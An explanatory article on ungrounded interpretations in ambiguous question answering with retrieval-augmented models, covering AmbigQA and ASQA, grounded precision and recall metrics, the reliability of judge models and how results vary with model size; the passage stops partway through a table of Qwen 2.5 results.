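# Ungrounded interpretations in ambiguous question answering, and how their rate changes with model size

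## Ambiguous questions and the passages that must support an answer

An ambiguous question has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different answers. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" A revolution that year replaced one ruler with another, so this seemingly precise question has more than one answer. An interpretation is one reading, written out as a question with a single answer, such as "Who ruled France at the end of 1830?" Many question-answering systems now use a language model, a program that has learned to write from large amounts of text, and give it documents to answer from. When a question is ambiguous, the model may offer an interpretation that none of the documents can answer. Researchers call such an interpretation ungrounded. A user who follows it up gets either no answer or one that can't be checked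 against the documents.

In their survey *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025) sort ambiguity into syntactic ambiguity ("I saw the man with a telescope", where either person may have the telescope), semantic ambiguity, where a word or phrase has several meanings, and contextual ambiguity, where the question leaves out a time, place or other circumstance that would settle its meaning. A system can respond by rewriting the question without telling the user, by writing a long answer that covers every reading, or by asking the user which reading they meant. All of these responses depend on a good list of readings.

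### "What is HP?" asked of a company's documents

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *Agentic Verification for Ambiguous Query Disambiguation* with the question "What is HP?" Suppose an employee types it into a search tool that covers only the company's own files. HP can stand for Hewlett-Packard, horsepower or Harry Potter, but the files mention only the first two.

The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system retrieves passages and a language model answers from them. A passage is a short piece of text from the corpus, which is the whole collection of documents. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

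The system has to find the few passages relevant to a question. In the design of Lewis and colleagues, a neural network turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, before the question arrives. A similar network then turns the question into a vector. The system scores each passage by the inner product of the two vectors and keeps the passages with the highest scores, five or ten in the original training runs. For "What is HP?", the search might return a page that introduces Hewlett-Packard as a supplier, a list of Hewlett-Packard products and a data sheet that explains an engine's horsepower.

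The model then receives the question together with the passages and writes its answer. Lewis and colleagues calculate the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* as a weighted sum over the retrieved passages *z*:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

An answer therefore scores well if passages that fit the question make it likely. Many later systems skip the sum and put all the passages into one prompt.

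An ambiguous question adds a step in which the model writes out the interpretations. In the HP case these should be "What is the company Hewlett-Packard?" and "What is horsepower?", each with an answer from its own passage. The order of the steps varies between systems. *Tree of Clarifications* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) retrieves passages first and has the model draw its interpretations from them. In a diversify-then-verify pipeline, the model writes interpretations without seeing any passages, the system searches once for each, and a later check removes the unsupported ones. Such a pipeline would search the company's files for Harry Potter and get results, because this type of search ranks passages and always returns a top five, however poor the match.

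### What makes an interpretation grounded

An interpretation is grounded if an available passage supports an answer to it, and ungrounded if none does. In the published version of the HP paper, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) describe ungrounded queries as ones that "cannot be answered from the corpus". An interpretation can therefore be true and sensible but still ungrounded. Harry Potter is a real series of novels, people do shorten the name to HP, and the open web has plenty of passages to support that interpretation. The company's files have none, so the interpretation is ungrounded there, but it would become grounded if someone uploaded a memo explaining what Harry Potter is.

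A passage on the right subject may still not support an answer. One passage in the example describes Hewlett-Packard's products but does not explain what HP is. If the files held nothing else on the company, "What is the company Hewlett-Packard?" would be ungrounded too, even though the search had found a relevant page. *Arctic Agentic RAG Episode 1* (2025), a plain-language account from Snowflake, the software company behind the work, therefore treats relevance and answerability as separate tests. Researchers often test answerability with a judge model, a language model that receives an interpretation and a passage and assesses whether the passage supports the interpretation.

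The word "available" in the definition is hard to apply because nobody can check every interpretation against 21 million passages. In practice, the passages that a search returns often stand in for the corpus. An interpretation may then fail because the corpus has nothing on it or because the search missed the right page. Lee, Hwang and colleagues ran the test on interpretations written by human annotators, and only 65% passed. The annotators had found their answers on Wikipedia, so some of the remaining 35% probably had support there, in passages that the judge model didn't receive.

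A model can produce ungrounded interpretations because it can draw on what it retains from training as well as on the passages. Answering or interpreting from that memory alone is called closed-book work. A model can still use this memory when it is given passages. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. They count this as an advantage, since a system that can only copy answers from passages would have scored zero on those questions. For a company that needs to trace every answer to a file, the same behaviour is a fault. In that case it is better for the model to abstain, which means declining to give an interpretation or an answer when the evidence does not support one.

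### Four errors that look alike

A reply to "What is HP?" can go wrong in several ways, and a single accuracy score does not separate them. If the model offers "What is Harry Potter?", the interpretation is ungrounded, even if the model summarizes the novels flawlessly. If it offers "What is the company Hewlett-Packard?" and then describes a maker of car engines, the interpretation is grounded but the answer is wrong. If it explains Hewlett-Packard correctly but leaves out horsepower, everything in the reply is supported, but an interpretation is missing. An employee who wanted to understand an engine rating would not learn that the files cover it.

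A merged interpretation mixes facts about different things that share a name. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) give the example "When is ACL 2024?" A web search returns pages on both the Austin City Limits music festival, held in October, and the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, held in August. An answer that "ACL 2024" takes place in August and October merges the two. Each month has a source, so checking each fact separately would not reveal the error. Lee, Ye and Choi consider merged answers the most problematic outcome because they can mislead. They are more lenient towards incomplete answers because, when one meaning is far more likely than the others, answering for that meaning alone can be more useful than abstaining.

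In a borderline case, a passage supports a question that is not a reading of the original. When asked "Who will host the next world cup 2022?", the system of Kim and colleagues produced "Who hosted the world cup 2018?" with the answer Russia. A test that checks only grounding would accept this question and its correct answer, even though the user did not ask about 2018.

The errors also trade off against one another. A model that lists more interpretations will miss fewer supported ones but is more likely to include ungrounded ones. If it offers only one safe interpretation per question, it can reach a very low ungrounded rate while omitting most of the interpretations the corpus supports. Researchers therefore pair grounded precision, the share of a model's interpretations that a passage can answer, with grounded recall, the share of the known supported interpretations that the model covers.

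*MRAG-Suite* (Ji, 2025) provides some evidence that ambiguity makes unsupported text more common. It compares 200 ambiguous questions with 200 clear ones in a multimodal test, where the evidence includes photographs, charts, slides and scanned pages as well as text. The procedure splits each long answer into small claims, and a model checks each claim against up to three images and three text passages. A claim counts as a hallucination if none of these items supports or contradicts it. The hallucination rate was 49.2% on the clear questions and 58.7% on the ambiguous ones, while accuracy on short answers fell from 23.5% to 17.6%. On the ambiguous questions, the model often settled on one sense and ignored the rest, or combined evidence for several senses into claims that no source supported.

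The comparison gives only a rough idea of the effect. Ji counted claims rather than interpretations, and a well-grounded interpretation can contain an unsupported claim. About half of the claims lacked support even when the question was clear, so ambiguity added to a problem that was already large. Ji also describes the set of clear questions as matched in one place and random in another. If it was random, the ambiguous questions may have been harder for reasons other than ambiguity.

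### AmbigQA and ASQA

Most experiments on ungrounded interpretations use questions from the AmbigNQ dataset. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset, along with a task that shares the paper's name. AmbigNQ contains 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, taken from an existing collection that researchers had used on the assumption that each question had one answer. More than half of the questions set aside for development and testing had several answers.

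Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the interpretations. Each worker received a question and searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer. A worker who found more than one edited the question as little as possible so that each version had exactly one answer. "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" became one question about the premiere at the Odeon Leicester Square (4 November 2001) and another about the release in cinemas (16 November 2001). Few people would suspect two answers before reading the Wikipedia page. Min and colleagues conclude that ambiguity depends on both the question and the corpus.

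In a sample of 100 questions, the most common source of ambiguity was an unclear reference to an event, which appeared in 39%. Unclear properties, such as whether an episode count includes a special, appeared in 27%, and unclear names in 23%. A question could have more than one source of ambiguity.

The annotators missed some interpretations. For development and test questions, two workers wrote interpretations independently and a third reviewed them; training questions had one worker and no review. Min and colleagues measured agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards both including right answers and leaving out wrong ones. Two workers writing answers independently scored 60.8 against each other. When the researchers checked 50 reviewed questions, their agreement with the workers was 89.0. People seem to agree fairly well on whether an answer is valid, but much less on the full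 list of answers. A model may therefore lose marks for a sensible, supported interpretation that the annotators overlooked.

Stelmakh and colleagues built ASQA from AmbigQA. They started with the 7,207 questions that at least one AmbigQA annotator had found ambiguous and dropped 417 that had more than six interpretations. They then removed 474 more because their own annotators had doubts about the interpretations. This left 6,316 questions, split into 4,353 for training, 948 for development and 1,015 for testing. ASQA keeps AmbigQA's interpretations and adds a long answer to each question, about 65 words on average, that explains why the question is ambiguous and how the short answers relate. Twenty-seven annotators wrote these answers after a training course that ended with an exam. Both Kim and colleagues and Lee, Hwang and colleagues run their tests on the development questions.

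Both datasets are built on Wikipedia, which makes them an imperfect stand-in for the HP case. Language models were almost certainly trained on much of Wikipedia, so what they learned will often match the corpus. It can differ sharply from what is in a company's private files, so tests on ASQA may understate how often a model answering from such files chooses a meaning that they do not contain.

### What model size means

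Model size is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion, and its Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion. Access to the right text can outweigh a large difference in size. In the original RAG experiments, the model that wrote the answers had 400 million parameters and scored 44.5% on Natural Questions when given passages, while a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters scored 34.5%.

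Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that errors from ungrounded interpretations fell from Llama 8B to Llama 70B and again to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The effect of size was not obvious in advance. A larger model tends to store more possible meanings of a term like "HP", so it can produce more readings that the corpus cannot support, but it may also be better at detecting that a passage does not answer a question.

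OpenAI, however, has not published the size of GPT-4o. This is now common, and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several of the most resource-intensive systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no published parameter counts. GPT-4o is a stronger model than either Llama, but outsiders cannot tell how much of its advantage comes from size and how much from its training data or methods. The two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, also differ in more than size because they come from different releases, 3.1 and 3.3.

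## How ungrounded interpretations are counted

Any claim that larger models produce fewer ungrounded interpretations depends on how researchers count them. Older measures compare a model's output with human-written interpretations and ignore the passages. Newer measures test whether a passage supports each interpretation, but the judge model they rely on can be wrong.

### Matching the human annotations

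For AmbigQA, Min and colleagues score a model's list of interpretations, each with a short answer. An interpretation gets zero if its answer is not on the annotators' list. Otherwise it gets up to one point, depending on how closely its wording resembles the annotators' version. Precision is the total score divided by the number of interpretations the model gave, and recall is the total divided by the number the annotators gave.

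One way to compare the wording is BLEU, a measure of overlapping words and phrases that comes from machine translation. A question can score well on BLEU even when it makes the wrong change. For example, if the original question is "Who made the play the crucible?" and the annotators' version is "Who wrote the play the crucible?", a model that offers "Who made the play the crucible in 2012?" still has most of the right words. Min and colleagues therefore added a stricter score that compares only the words added to or deleted from the original question, and on that score this attempt gets zero.

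Neither version takes the passages into account, so an interpretation on the annotators' list earns credit even if the model had no passage to support it.

ASQA asks for one long answer instead of a list, so Stelmakh and colleagues use different measures. String exact match is the share of the annotators' short answers that appear word for word in the long answer. For Disambig-F1, a small language model called RoBERTa reads the long answer and tries to answer each of the annotators' interpretations from it:

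Disambig-F1 = (1/N) · Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ φ(ŷₖᵢ, yₖᵢ)

Here N is the number of ambiguous questions and nₖ is the number of annotated interpretations of question k. For interpretation i of that question, yₖᵢ is the annotators' short answer and ŷₖᵢ is RoBERTa's. The function φ measures the word overlap between the two answers, from 0 to 1. Published scores are the result multiplied by 100.

Disambig-F1 is good at ranking systems by how many of the annotated interpretations they answer. Stelmakh and colleagues compared it with human judgments of six sets of answers to 45 questions and found a correlation of 0.994. But its absolute scores tend to be low. Trained annotators who could see the short answers scored only 77.4.

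Stelmakh and colleagues caution that both measures capture only recall. An invented interpretation does not directly lower either score, although it may lower a separate score for similarity to the human-written answer or cause RoBERTa to make errors. The measures also favour long answers. A search system that returned only its top passage, about 197 words long, scored 45.0% on string match, while a language model that wrote 72-word answers from five passages scored 41.0%.

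A model can also score well from memory. *Diversify-verify-adapt* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 38.5 on Disambig-F1 without passages and 39.6 with them. Even a much smaller model, with 400 million parameters, reproduced 7.1% of the short answers word for word without passages in *Model Analysis & Evaluation for Ambiguous Question Answering* (Papakostas and Papadopoulou, 2023). Many of these answers were no doubt correct, and Wikipedia supports them somewhere, but the measure gives the same credit to an answer from memory as to one from a passage. If the reference list for "What is HP?" included Harry Potter, a company's search tool would get credit for explaining the novels even if none of the company's files mentioned them.

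### Grounded precision, recall and F1

Lee and colleagues, who posed the HP question, replace the match with annotations by a test of support:

G-Precision = (1/|Q̂|) · Σ V(q̂, p̂), summed over every q̂ in Q̂

G-Recall = (1/|Q̄|) · Σ V(q̄, p̂), summed over every q̄ in Q̄

G-F₁ = 2 · G-Precision · G-Recall / (G-Precision + G-Recall)

Q̂ is the set of interpretations the system offers for one ambiguous question, and |Q̂| is their number. q̂ is one of these interpretations, and p̂ is the passage the system cites for it. V is 1 if the judge model classifies the passage as supporting the interpretation and 0 otherwise. Q̄ is the set of known interpretations that have support, and q̄ is one of them. G-F₁ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average.

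Suppose the company's files also use HP for "high pressure" and "home page", so that HP has four supported readings. A system offers Hewlett-Packard, horsepower and Harry Potter. Two of its three interpretations have support, so grounded precision is 2/3, or 0.67. It covers two of the four supported readings, so grounded recall is 2/4, or 0.50. The harmonic mean of precision and recall is 0.57.

If the system then adds "What are hit points?", a question about a video game term that does not appear in the files, precision drops to 2/4, or 0.50. Recall stays at 0.50 because the added question is not in Q̄, so it changes neither the sum nor its divisor.

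This conflicts with Lee and colleagues' claim that grounded recall penalizes ungrounded interpretations such as Harry Potter. They also predict that systems favouring ungrounded variety will score significantly lower on grounded recall than on the older recall. The formula penalizes such an interpretation only in the weak sense that it no longer earns credit for matching an unsupported interpretation on the human list. Their results do not show the predicted drop. When they ran a diversify-then-verify pipeline without its verification step, which leaves all the ungrounded interpretations in, its recall was four to five points higher on the grounded measure than on the older one with each of the three language models they tried. The problem did appear in grounded precision, where the unverified pipeline scored lowest of any method with every model, even though it had the highest recall on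 the older measure.

The reference set for recall is also unusual:

Q̄ = { q in Q̂ ∪ Q̃ such that V(q, p̂) = 1 }

Q̃ is the set of human interpretations, and Q̄ combines the supported ones with the system's own supported output. This is because annotators miss valid readings, and a system should not be penalized for finding them. But each system's output then changes the list it is scored against. If the system in the HP example found a fifth, unlisted reading that was supported, its recall would rise from 2/4 to 3/5, whereas against a fixed list of four it would stay at 2/4. Two rephrasings of the same reading could also count as two successes unless someone removes the duplicates, and every mistaken "yes" from the judge raises recall as well as precision. Pooling the verified interpretations of all the systems under comparison would at least give them a common list.

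The recall formula also uses the system's passages rather than its list of interpretations. Taken literally, it counts the horsepower interpretation as recalled if the system cites a passage that explains horsepower, even if the system never offers that interpretation.

When a system abstains by offering no interpretation, its precision is undefined, because it becomes zero divided by zero. One method in the experiment averaged 0.93 interpretations per question with the smallest model, so it must have abstained on at least 7% of the questions.

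### What the judge model sees

The judge model is told to "decide if the passage can support the answer", but its listed inputs are only the interpretation and the passage. It therefore checks whether the passage could answer the interpretation, not whether the system's answer is right. This suits a count of ungrounded interpretations, since a wrong answer to a supported interpretation is a separate error. The judge must reply "Yes" or "No", which is less precise because a passage that answers half of an interpretation has to count as full support or none.

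Some methods generate interpretations without citing a passage. For these, Lee and colleagues give the judge model passages retrieved for the original question, which they call a proxy for the whole corpus. They do not name the model or report how its verdicts compare with those of human raters.

### Why human interpretations score only 65.47%

The human interpretations in ASQA have a grounded precision of 65.47%, even though their writers found the answers on Wikipedia. Lee and colleagues take the failures as evidence that the older measures reward interpretations with no grounding in the corpus, but errors in the annotations, the search or the judge could also explain them.

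Some of the annotations are doubtful. AmbigQA's reviewers changed the annotations for 24% of the development questions, and Papakostas and Papadopoulou found ASQA questions whose only ambiguity was which year "this year" or "last year" meant. But the reviewers' changes went into the dataset, ASQA's makers removed hundreds of questions that their annotators had queried, and Min and colleagues agreed closely with the reviewed answers. Bad annotations seem unlikely to account for a third of the total.

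The search is a more likely cause. AmbigQA's workers usually ran several searches and opened several Wikipedia pages for each question, while Lee and colleagues' main set-up runs one search and keeps 20 passages. When In and colleagues ran a similar test with a different search system, a single search returned all of the annotated answers for only 34.6% of ASQA questions and none for 15.7%. Searching with the annotators' own interpretations helped only a little, raising the share of questions for which five passages covered the answers from 35.2% to 41.5%.

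To help the people writing ASQA's long answers, Stelmakh and colleagues searched the pages that AmbigQA's workers had visited for a paragraph supporting each interpretation. Their automatic procedure kept a paragraph only if it contained the short answer and shared enough distinctive words with the interpretation. Even on these pages, it found a paragraph for only 45% of the interpretations.

The same model can look unreliable or fairly good at fact-checking depending on what its search finds. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), a model judged 63 claims from a collection called AVeriTeC. It judged 38.1% correctly when it had only three passages from one search, 47.6% when it could ask for a second search, and 87.3% when it received the correct evidence. On 55 claims about climate, the gap between one search and the correct evidence was much smaller, 60.0% against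 70.9%. The effect therefore depends on the material, and the experiment tested claims rather than interpretations.

This makes it risky to use 65.47% as a human benchmark. The best system in the experiment scored 92.8%, but it wrote each interpretation from a passage and then cited that passage to the judge. The human annotators wrote theirs from pages that the judge may never have seen. The system's higher score means that its interpretations fit the passages it had, not that Wikipedia supports them better than the human ones.

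One remedy is to run the search before anyone writes the interpretations. *CondAmbigQA* (2025), a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, bases its annotations on retrieved fragments of Wikipedia, so people and models can work from the same evidence.

### How reliable judge models are

The remaining possible source of error is the judge. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison with human raters. For this track of TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems, 45 systems wrote answers with a citation for each sentence. Human raters and GPT-4o then decided whether the first passage cited for a sentence supported it fully, partially or not at all.

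GPT-4o and the human raters chose the same label for 56% of the 6,742 pairs that the humans rated without seeing GPT-4o's label. On a separate set of questions, where the raters could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, agreement was 72%. Some of that difference may come from raters deferring to the model.

GPT-4o was much more lenient than the humans. It found no support in 1,211 pairs, while the humans found none in 2,338. Of the pairs that the humans called unsupported, GPT-4o agreed on about 39%, but rated 44% as partially supported and 17% as fully supported. One of its typical mistakes was to find partial support when the passage only shared a theme with the sentence. A judge that makes this mistake would accept the list of Hewlett-Packard products as an explanation of what HP is.

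The human raters also made mistakes. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-rate 537 pairs on which the human and GPT-4o had disagreed. For the pairs first rated from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original rater 31% of the time. The original raters had overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and had occasionally marked full support when the passage did not give it, perhaps because they already knew the fact. GPT-4o's true miss rate is therefore probably lower than the raw comparison with human ratings suggests.

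Several studies from 2026 test newer judges, and most find closer agreement. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) examined 11,943 claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited YouTube videos. Three judge models compared each claim with the video's transcript, title and description. One human annotator found 46 unsupported claims in a sample of 101. Gemini 3 Flash caught all of them, GPT-5.2 missed one and Grok 4.1 Fast missed seven. The comparison may favor Gemini 3 Flash, since its own verdicts determined which claims were sampled.

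*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests a judge on clinical claims, each paired with a verbatim quote from a source. Two human annotators checked 70 pairs and confirmed all 30 that the judge had called fully supported. In every disagreement, the judge was stricter than the human. The judge in *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a small OpenAI model that classifies citation failures in AI search, also came close to the human verdicts. Agreement was weaker in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), where GPT-5.4 rated how well a student-policy assistant had grounded its answers.

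The table reports some results as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between judges and corrects it for chance. If nearly every answer has support, two judges who always reply "Yes" will agree without any skill. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Study | Judge model | What it judged | Agreement with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
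| Thakur and colleagues | GPT-4o | Sentence and cited web passage, three levels | 56% |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast | Claim and text from the cited video | 80.4–95.0% |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | deepseek-v4-flash | Clinical claim and quote, three levels | 88.6–91.4%, kappa 0.81–0.86 |
| *Verified Misguidance* | gpt-4o-mini | Five aspects of citation failure | kappa 0.79–0.88 |
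| *Unjamming Deferrals* | GPT-5.4 | Groundedness of an answer, scored 0–2 | kappa 0.40 |

The table can't be used to rank the judges because their tasks differ too much. Checking a claim against a short quote is easier than checking it against a long passage, and none of these studies asked a judge whether a passage could answer an interpretation. Average scores are also weak evidence of reliability. In the GPT-5.4 result, the judge's average (1.667) was almost the same as the human average (1.632), although they often disagreed about individual answers.

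Even good judges can disagree about the overall rate. In the YouTube audit, the measured share of unsupported claims ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on how strict the judge was. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator accepted, apparently because it more readily judged claims to be overstated. A single figure for ungrounded interpretations therefore means little without the judge's name and instructions.

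Comparisons between models are somewhat safer if the same judge marks them all. If a judge accepts 95% of supported interpretations and wrongly accepts 15% of unsupported ones, a model with a true grounded precision of 60% would score 63%, and a model with 90% would score 87%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 24, but the order stays the same. The TREC results fit this pattern, in that GPT-4o and the human raters ranked the 45 systems similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.79, despite their disagreements over single sentences.

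The argument fails if the judge makes different mistakes for different models. A stronger model may write unsupported interpretations that sound more plausible, and a lenient judge would then accept more of them and exaggerate the benefit of size. Adding a second judge model may not expose this, because language models can share biases. On the disputed TREC pairs that humans had rated from scratch, Llama 3.1 405B had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the original human raters. Other pairs of judges agree less. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same verdict on 78.2% of 220 answers, with a kappa of only 0.353. Since Lee and colleagues do not name their judge, readers cannot tell whether GPT-4o was judging its own interpretations when it outperformed the two Llama models.

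## Early comparisons of model size on ASQA: random passages and checked citations

The first studies to compare model sizes on ASQA scored whole answers rather than individual interpretations, and looked for signs that the answers depended on the passages. In 2023, one study gave models random passages to see whether their scores fell, and another checked whether the passages a model cited supported each sentence. A score from 2024 also reflected whether a model declined to answer when the passages did not contain enough information.

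The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of 2026, and later studies check support more directly. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes a move towards using language models to judge support and scoring each claim separately. The early work still matters because it contains the first evidence on whether larger models stay closer to their passages, though that evidence is mixed.

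### What happens when the passages are random

Papakostas and Papadopoulou trained BART-base (140 million parameters), T5-base (220 million) and BART-large (400 million) on ASQA. All three are encoder-decoder models, in which one part of the network processes the question and passages and another generates the answer. All three used the same search system.

They tested each model with the three highest-ranked passages from the search and with three passages drawn at random from Wikipedia. With random passages, a model's score should fall sharply if it takes its answers from the passages and barely change if it answers from memory. For comparison, they also trained a closed-book version of each model that was given only the question.

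Their main score, DR, combines two measures:

DR = √(Disambig-F1 · ROUGE-L)

Disambig-F1 reflects how many of the annotated interpretations an answer resolves. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other, in both the answer and a human-written one.

| Model | Parameters | Retrieved passages | No passages | Random passages |
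|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 140 million | 23.7 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 24.5 | 9.1 | 3.7 |
| BART-large | 400 million | 27.5 | 12.2 | 7.2 |

All three models lost more than half of their DR score when given random passages, and Papakostas and Papadopoulou conclude that the models are well grounded overall. DR understates the fall, because an answer can share many words with the human answer without resolving the ambiguity. On Disambig-F1 alone, BART-base dropped from 16.5 to 3.5, T5-base from 17.8 to 0.7, and BART-large from 20.8 to 2.2.

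Only BART-base did better with random passages than its closed-book version did with no passages. Papakostas and Papadopoulou speculate that models with too few parameters may rely more on the question than on the evidence. If so, larger models would be better grounded.

Three models are too few to establish that size is the cause, and some of the results are evidence against it. If size were the cause, T5-base should fall between the two BART models, but with random passages it scored lower than both. Only the BART models belong to the same family, and training had a large effect within that family too. A version of BART-large with extra training on another question-answering dataset scored 9.5 with random passages instead of 7.2, which closes most of the gap to BART-base without any change in size.

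BART-base also made good use of relevant passages, which raised its Disambig-F1 from 2.8 to 16.5. It may have been better at ignoring useless text, which is a strength in a search tool. The random-passage test can't distinguish that ability from a general neglect of evidence.

In an appendix, Papakostas and Papadopoulou also make the opposite guess about size. Stelmakh and colleagues had reported invented content from T5-large, which is almost twice the size of BART-large, while Papakostas and Papadopoulou found none in the answers they inspected from their own best model. They suggest that the larger model may use its context better but also be overconfident. They lacked the hardware to test anything bigger than BART-large, so they could not pursue either guess.

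The test has a more basic limit for ungrounded interpretations, because it measures only how much a model depends on its passages on average across questions. A model could take Hewlett-Packard and horsepower from a company's files, add Harry Potter from memory, and still lose most of its score when random text replaces the files.

### ALCE and the citation check

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) tests each sentence of an answer rather than the answer as a whole. Its benchmark, ALCE, uses three datasets, including ASQA. The model is given a question and a few 100-word passages, and told to cite passages for every factual claim. TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then checks whether the cited passages support each sentence.

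For a sentence *s* that cites the set of passages *C*, citation recall is:

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

Here φ is TRUE's output for all the cited passages joined together. An answer's recall is the average of φ over its sentences. Despite its name, this measure is closer to grounded precision than to grounded recall, because it is the share of the model's sentences that are supported.

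Citation precision looks for citations that do no work. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it cannot support the sentence alone and the other citations can support it without *c*:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation earns a point for precision if the sentence is fully supported and the citation is not irrelevant. If a sentence about Hewlett-Packard cites a supplier page that supports it and an engine data sheet that does not, the sentence has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2.

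Gao and colleagues tested several families of open models on ASQA, including LLaMA, Meta's original 2023 model; Vicuna, a version of LLaMA further trained to follow instructions; and LLaMA-2-Chat, Meta's instruction-following model from the next generation.

| Family | Size | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 7B | 6.2 | 9.2 |
| LLaMA | 13B | 10.6 | 15.4 |
| LLaMA | 33B | 19.5 | 23.0 |
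| Vicuna | 7B | 40.3 | 42.6 |
| Vicuna | 13B | 51.1 | 50.1 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 7B | 50.9 | 47.5 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 13B | 38.4 | 39.4 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 70B | 62.9 | 61.3 |

The largest model in each family did best, but LLaMA-2-Chat did worse at 13B than at 7B. The scores are averages of three runs that varied by several points, so chance may explain part of this drop, but probably not all of it, because the 13B model also had lower citation recall than the 7B model on ALCE's other two datasets, though by smaller margins. Testing only these two sizes would have suggested that larger models cite less reliably.

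Training on instructions affected citation recall more than size did. Vicuna 7B had twice the recall of LLaMA 33B, a model almost five times as large. Gao and colleagues found that the original LLaMA models could copy facts from the passages but often cited the wrong source or none. A well-supported sentence with no citation scores zero, so the low LLaMA scores partly reflect a failure to follow the format and don't cleanly measure unsupported content.

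The stronger closed models were similarly uneven. With five passages, GPT-4 had lower citation recall than ChatGPT, OpenAI's weaker model at the time (68.5 against 73.6), but slightly higher citation precision (75.6 against 72.5).

ChatGPT's answers contained 38.3% of the annotators' short answers when it was given no passages and 40.4% when it was given them. Gao and colleagues then attached the best-matching retrieved passage to each sentence of the closed-book answers. Citation recall for these answers was 26.7, compared with 73.6 for the answers ChatGPT wrote from passages.

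TRUE checks citations reasonably well. On a sample of the ASQA answers, human raters gave ChatGPT a citation recall of 74.7 and Vicuna 13B 51.6, while TRUE's scores were 75.3 and 50.3. Across the whole human evaluation, TRUE's individual judgments agreed substantially with the raters' on recall (a kappa of 0.698) and moderately on precision (0.525). Agreement on precision was lower because TRUE cannot detect partial support.

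The checker became less reliable once a system used its scores to select answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one that TRUE rated highest. Citation recall rose by 8.6 points when measured by TRUE but by only 4.6 when measured by human raters.

ALCE is still in use. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found nine studies that reused it as a benchmark, and *FineRef* (2026), a method for correcting citation errors, reports ALCE's citation scores on ASQA. *FineRef* adds a measure of correctness that counts only what the retrieved passages support, not facts the model may have memorized.

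### Trust-Score and the effect of training small models

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* that ALCE measures correctness on ASQA with string exact match, which gives full credit to answers a model gives from memory.

Their alternative, Trust-Score, is the average of three parts:

Trust-Score = ⅓ · (F1-AC + F1-GR + F1-GC)

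F1-AC measures correct answers, but only those that the passages support. For a single question, the score is:

AC = |A_G ∩ A_D ∩ A_R| / |A_G ∩ A_D|

A_G is the set of annotated answers, A_D the set of answers found in the passages, and A_R the set of answers in the model's response. Suppose the annotators of "What is HP?" listed Hewlett-Packard, horsepower and Harry Potter, and the passages support only the first two. A model that explains Hewlett-Packard and Harry Potter would score 2/3 under ALCE's measure and 1/2 under this measure.

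F1-GR measures whether the model answers when the passages contain at least one annotated answer and declines when they contain none. F1-GC combines ALCE's citation recall and precision for the questions that the model answered. A sentence about Harry Potter that no cited passage supports would lower F1-GC. Trust-Score therefore penalizes an ungrounded interpretation, but it averages F1-GC with two other measures, so the penalty can't be read from the overall score.

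The score also depends on how the passages are checked for answers. One question asks how many state parks Virginia has, and the annotated answer is 38. A simple text search would find that answer in a retrieved passage that mentions "38 miles" of the Appalachian Trail. Song and colleagues use TRUE to reject such matches. With TRUE, 610 of the 948 ASQA questions count as answerable from the passages, compared with 779 without it.

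To improve the score, Song and colleagues built Trust-Align, a training set of about 19,000 examples, each with a good and a bad response to the same question and passages. GPT-4 wrote the good responses by joining supported answers, except where the right response was to decline. The bad responses came from a small model that made mistakes such as unsupported answers and wrong citations. Training made the good responses more likely and the bad ones less likely.

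The clearest size comparison uses Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The "prompted" models received instructions and two worked examples but no special training.

| Qwen 2.5 | Trust-Score, prompted | Trust-Score, trained | Citation part, prompted | Citation part, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 22.8 | 54.8 | 0.4 | 52.4 |
| 1.5B | 33.0 | 60.6 | 6.7 | 66.8 |
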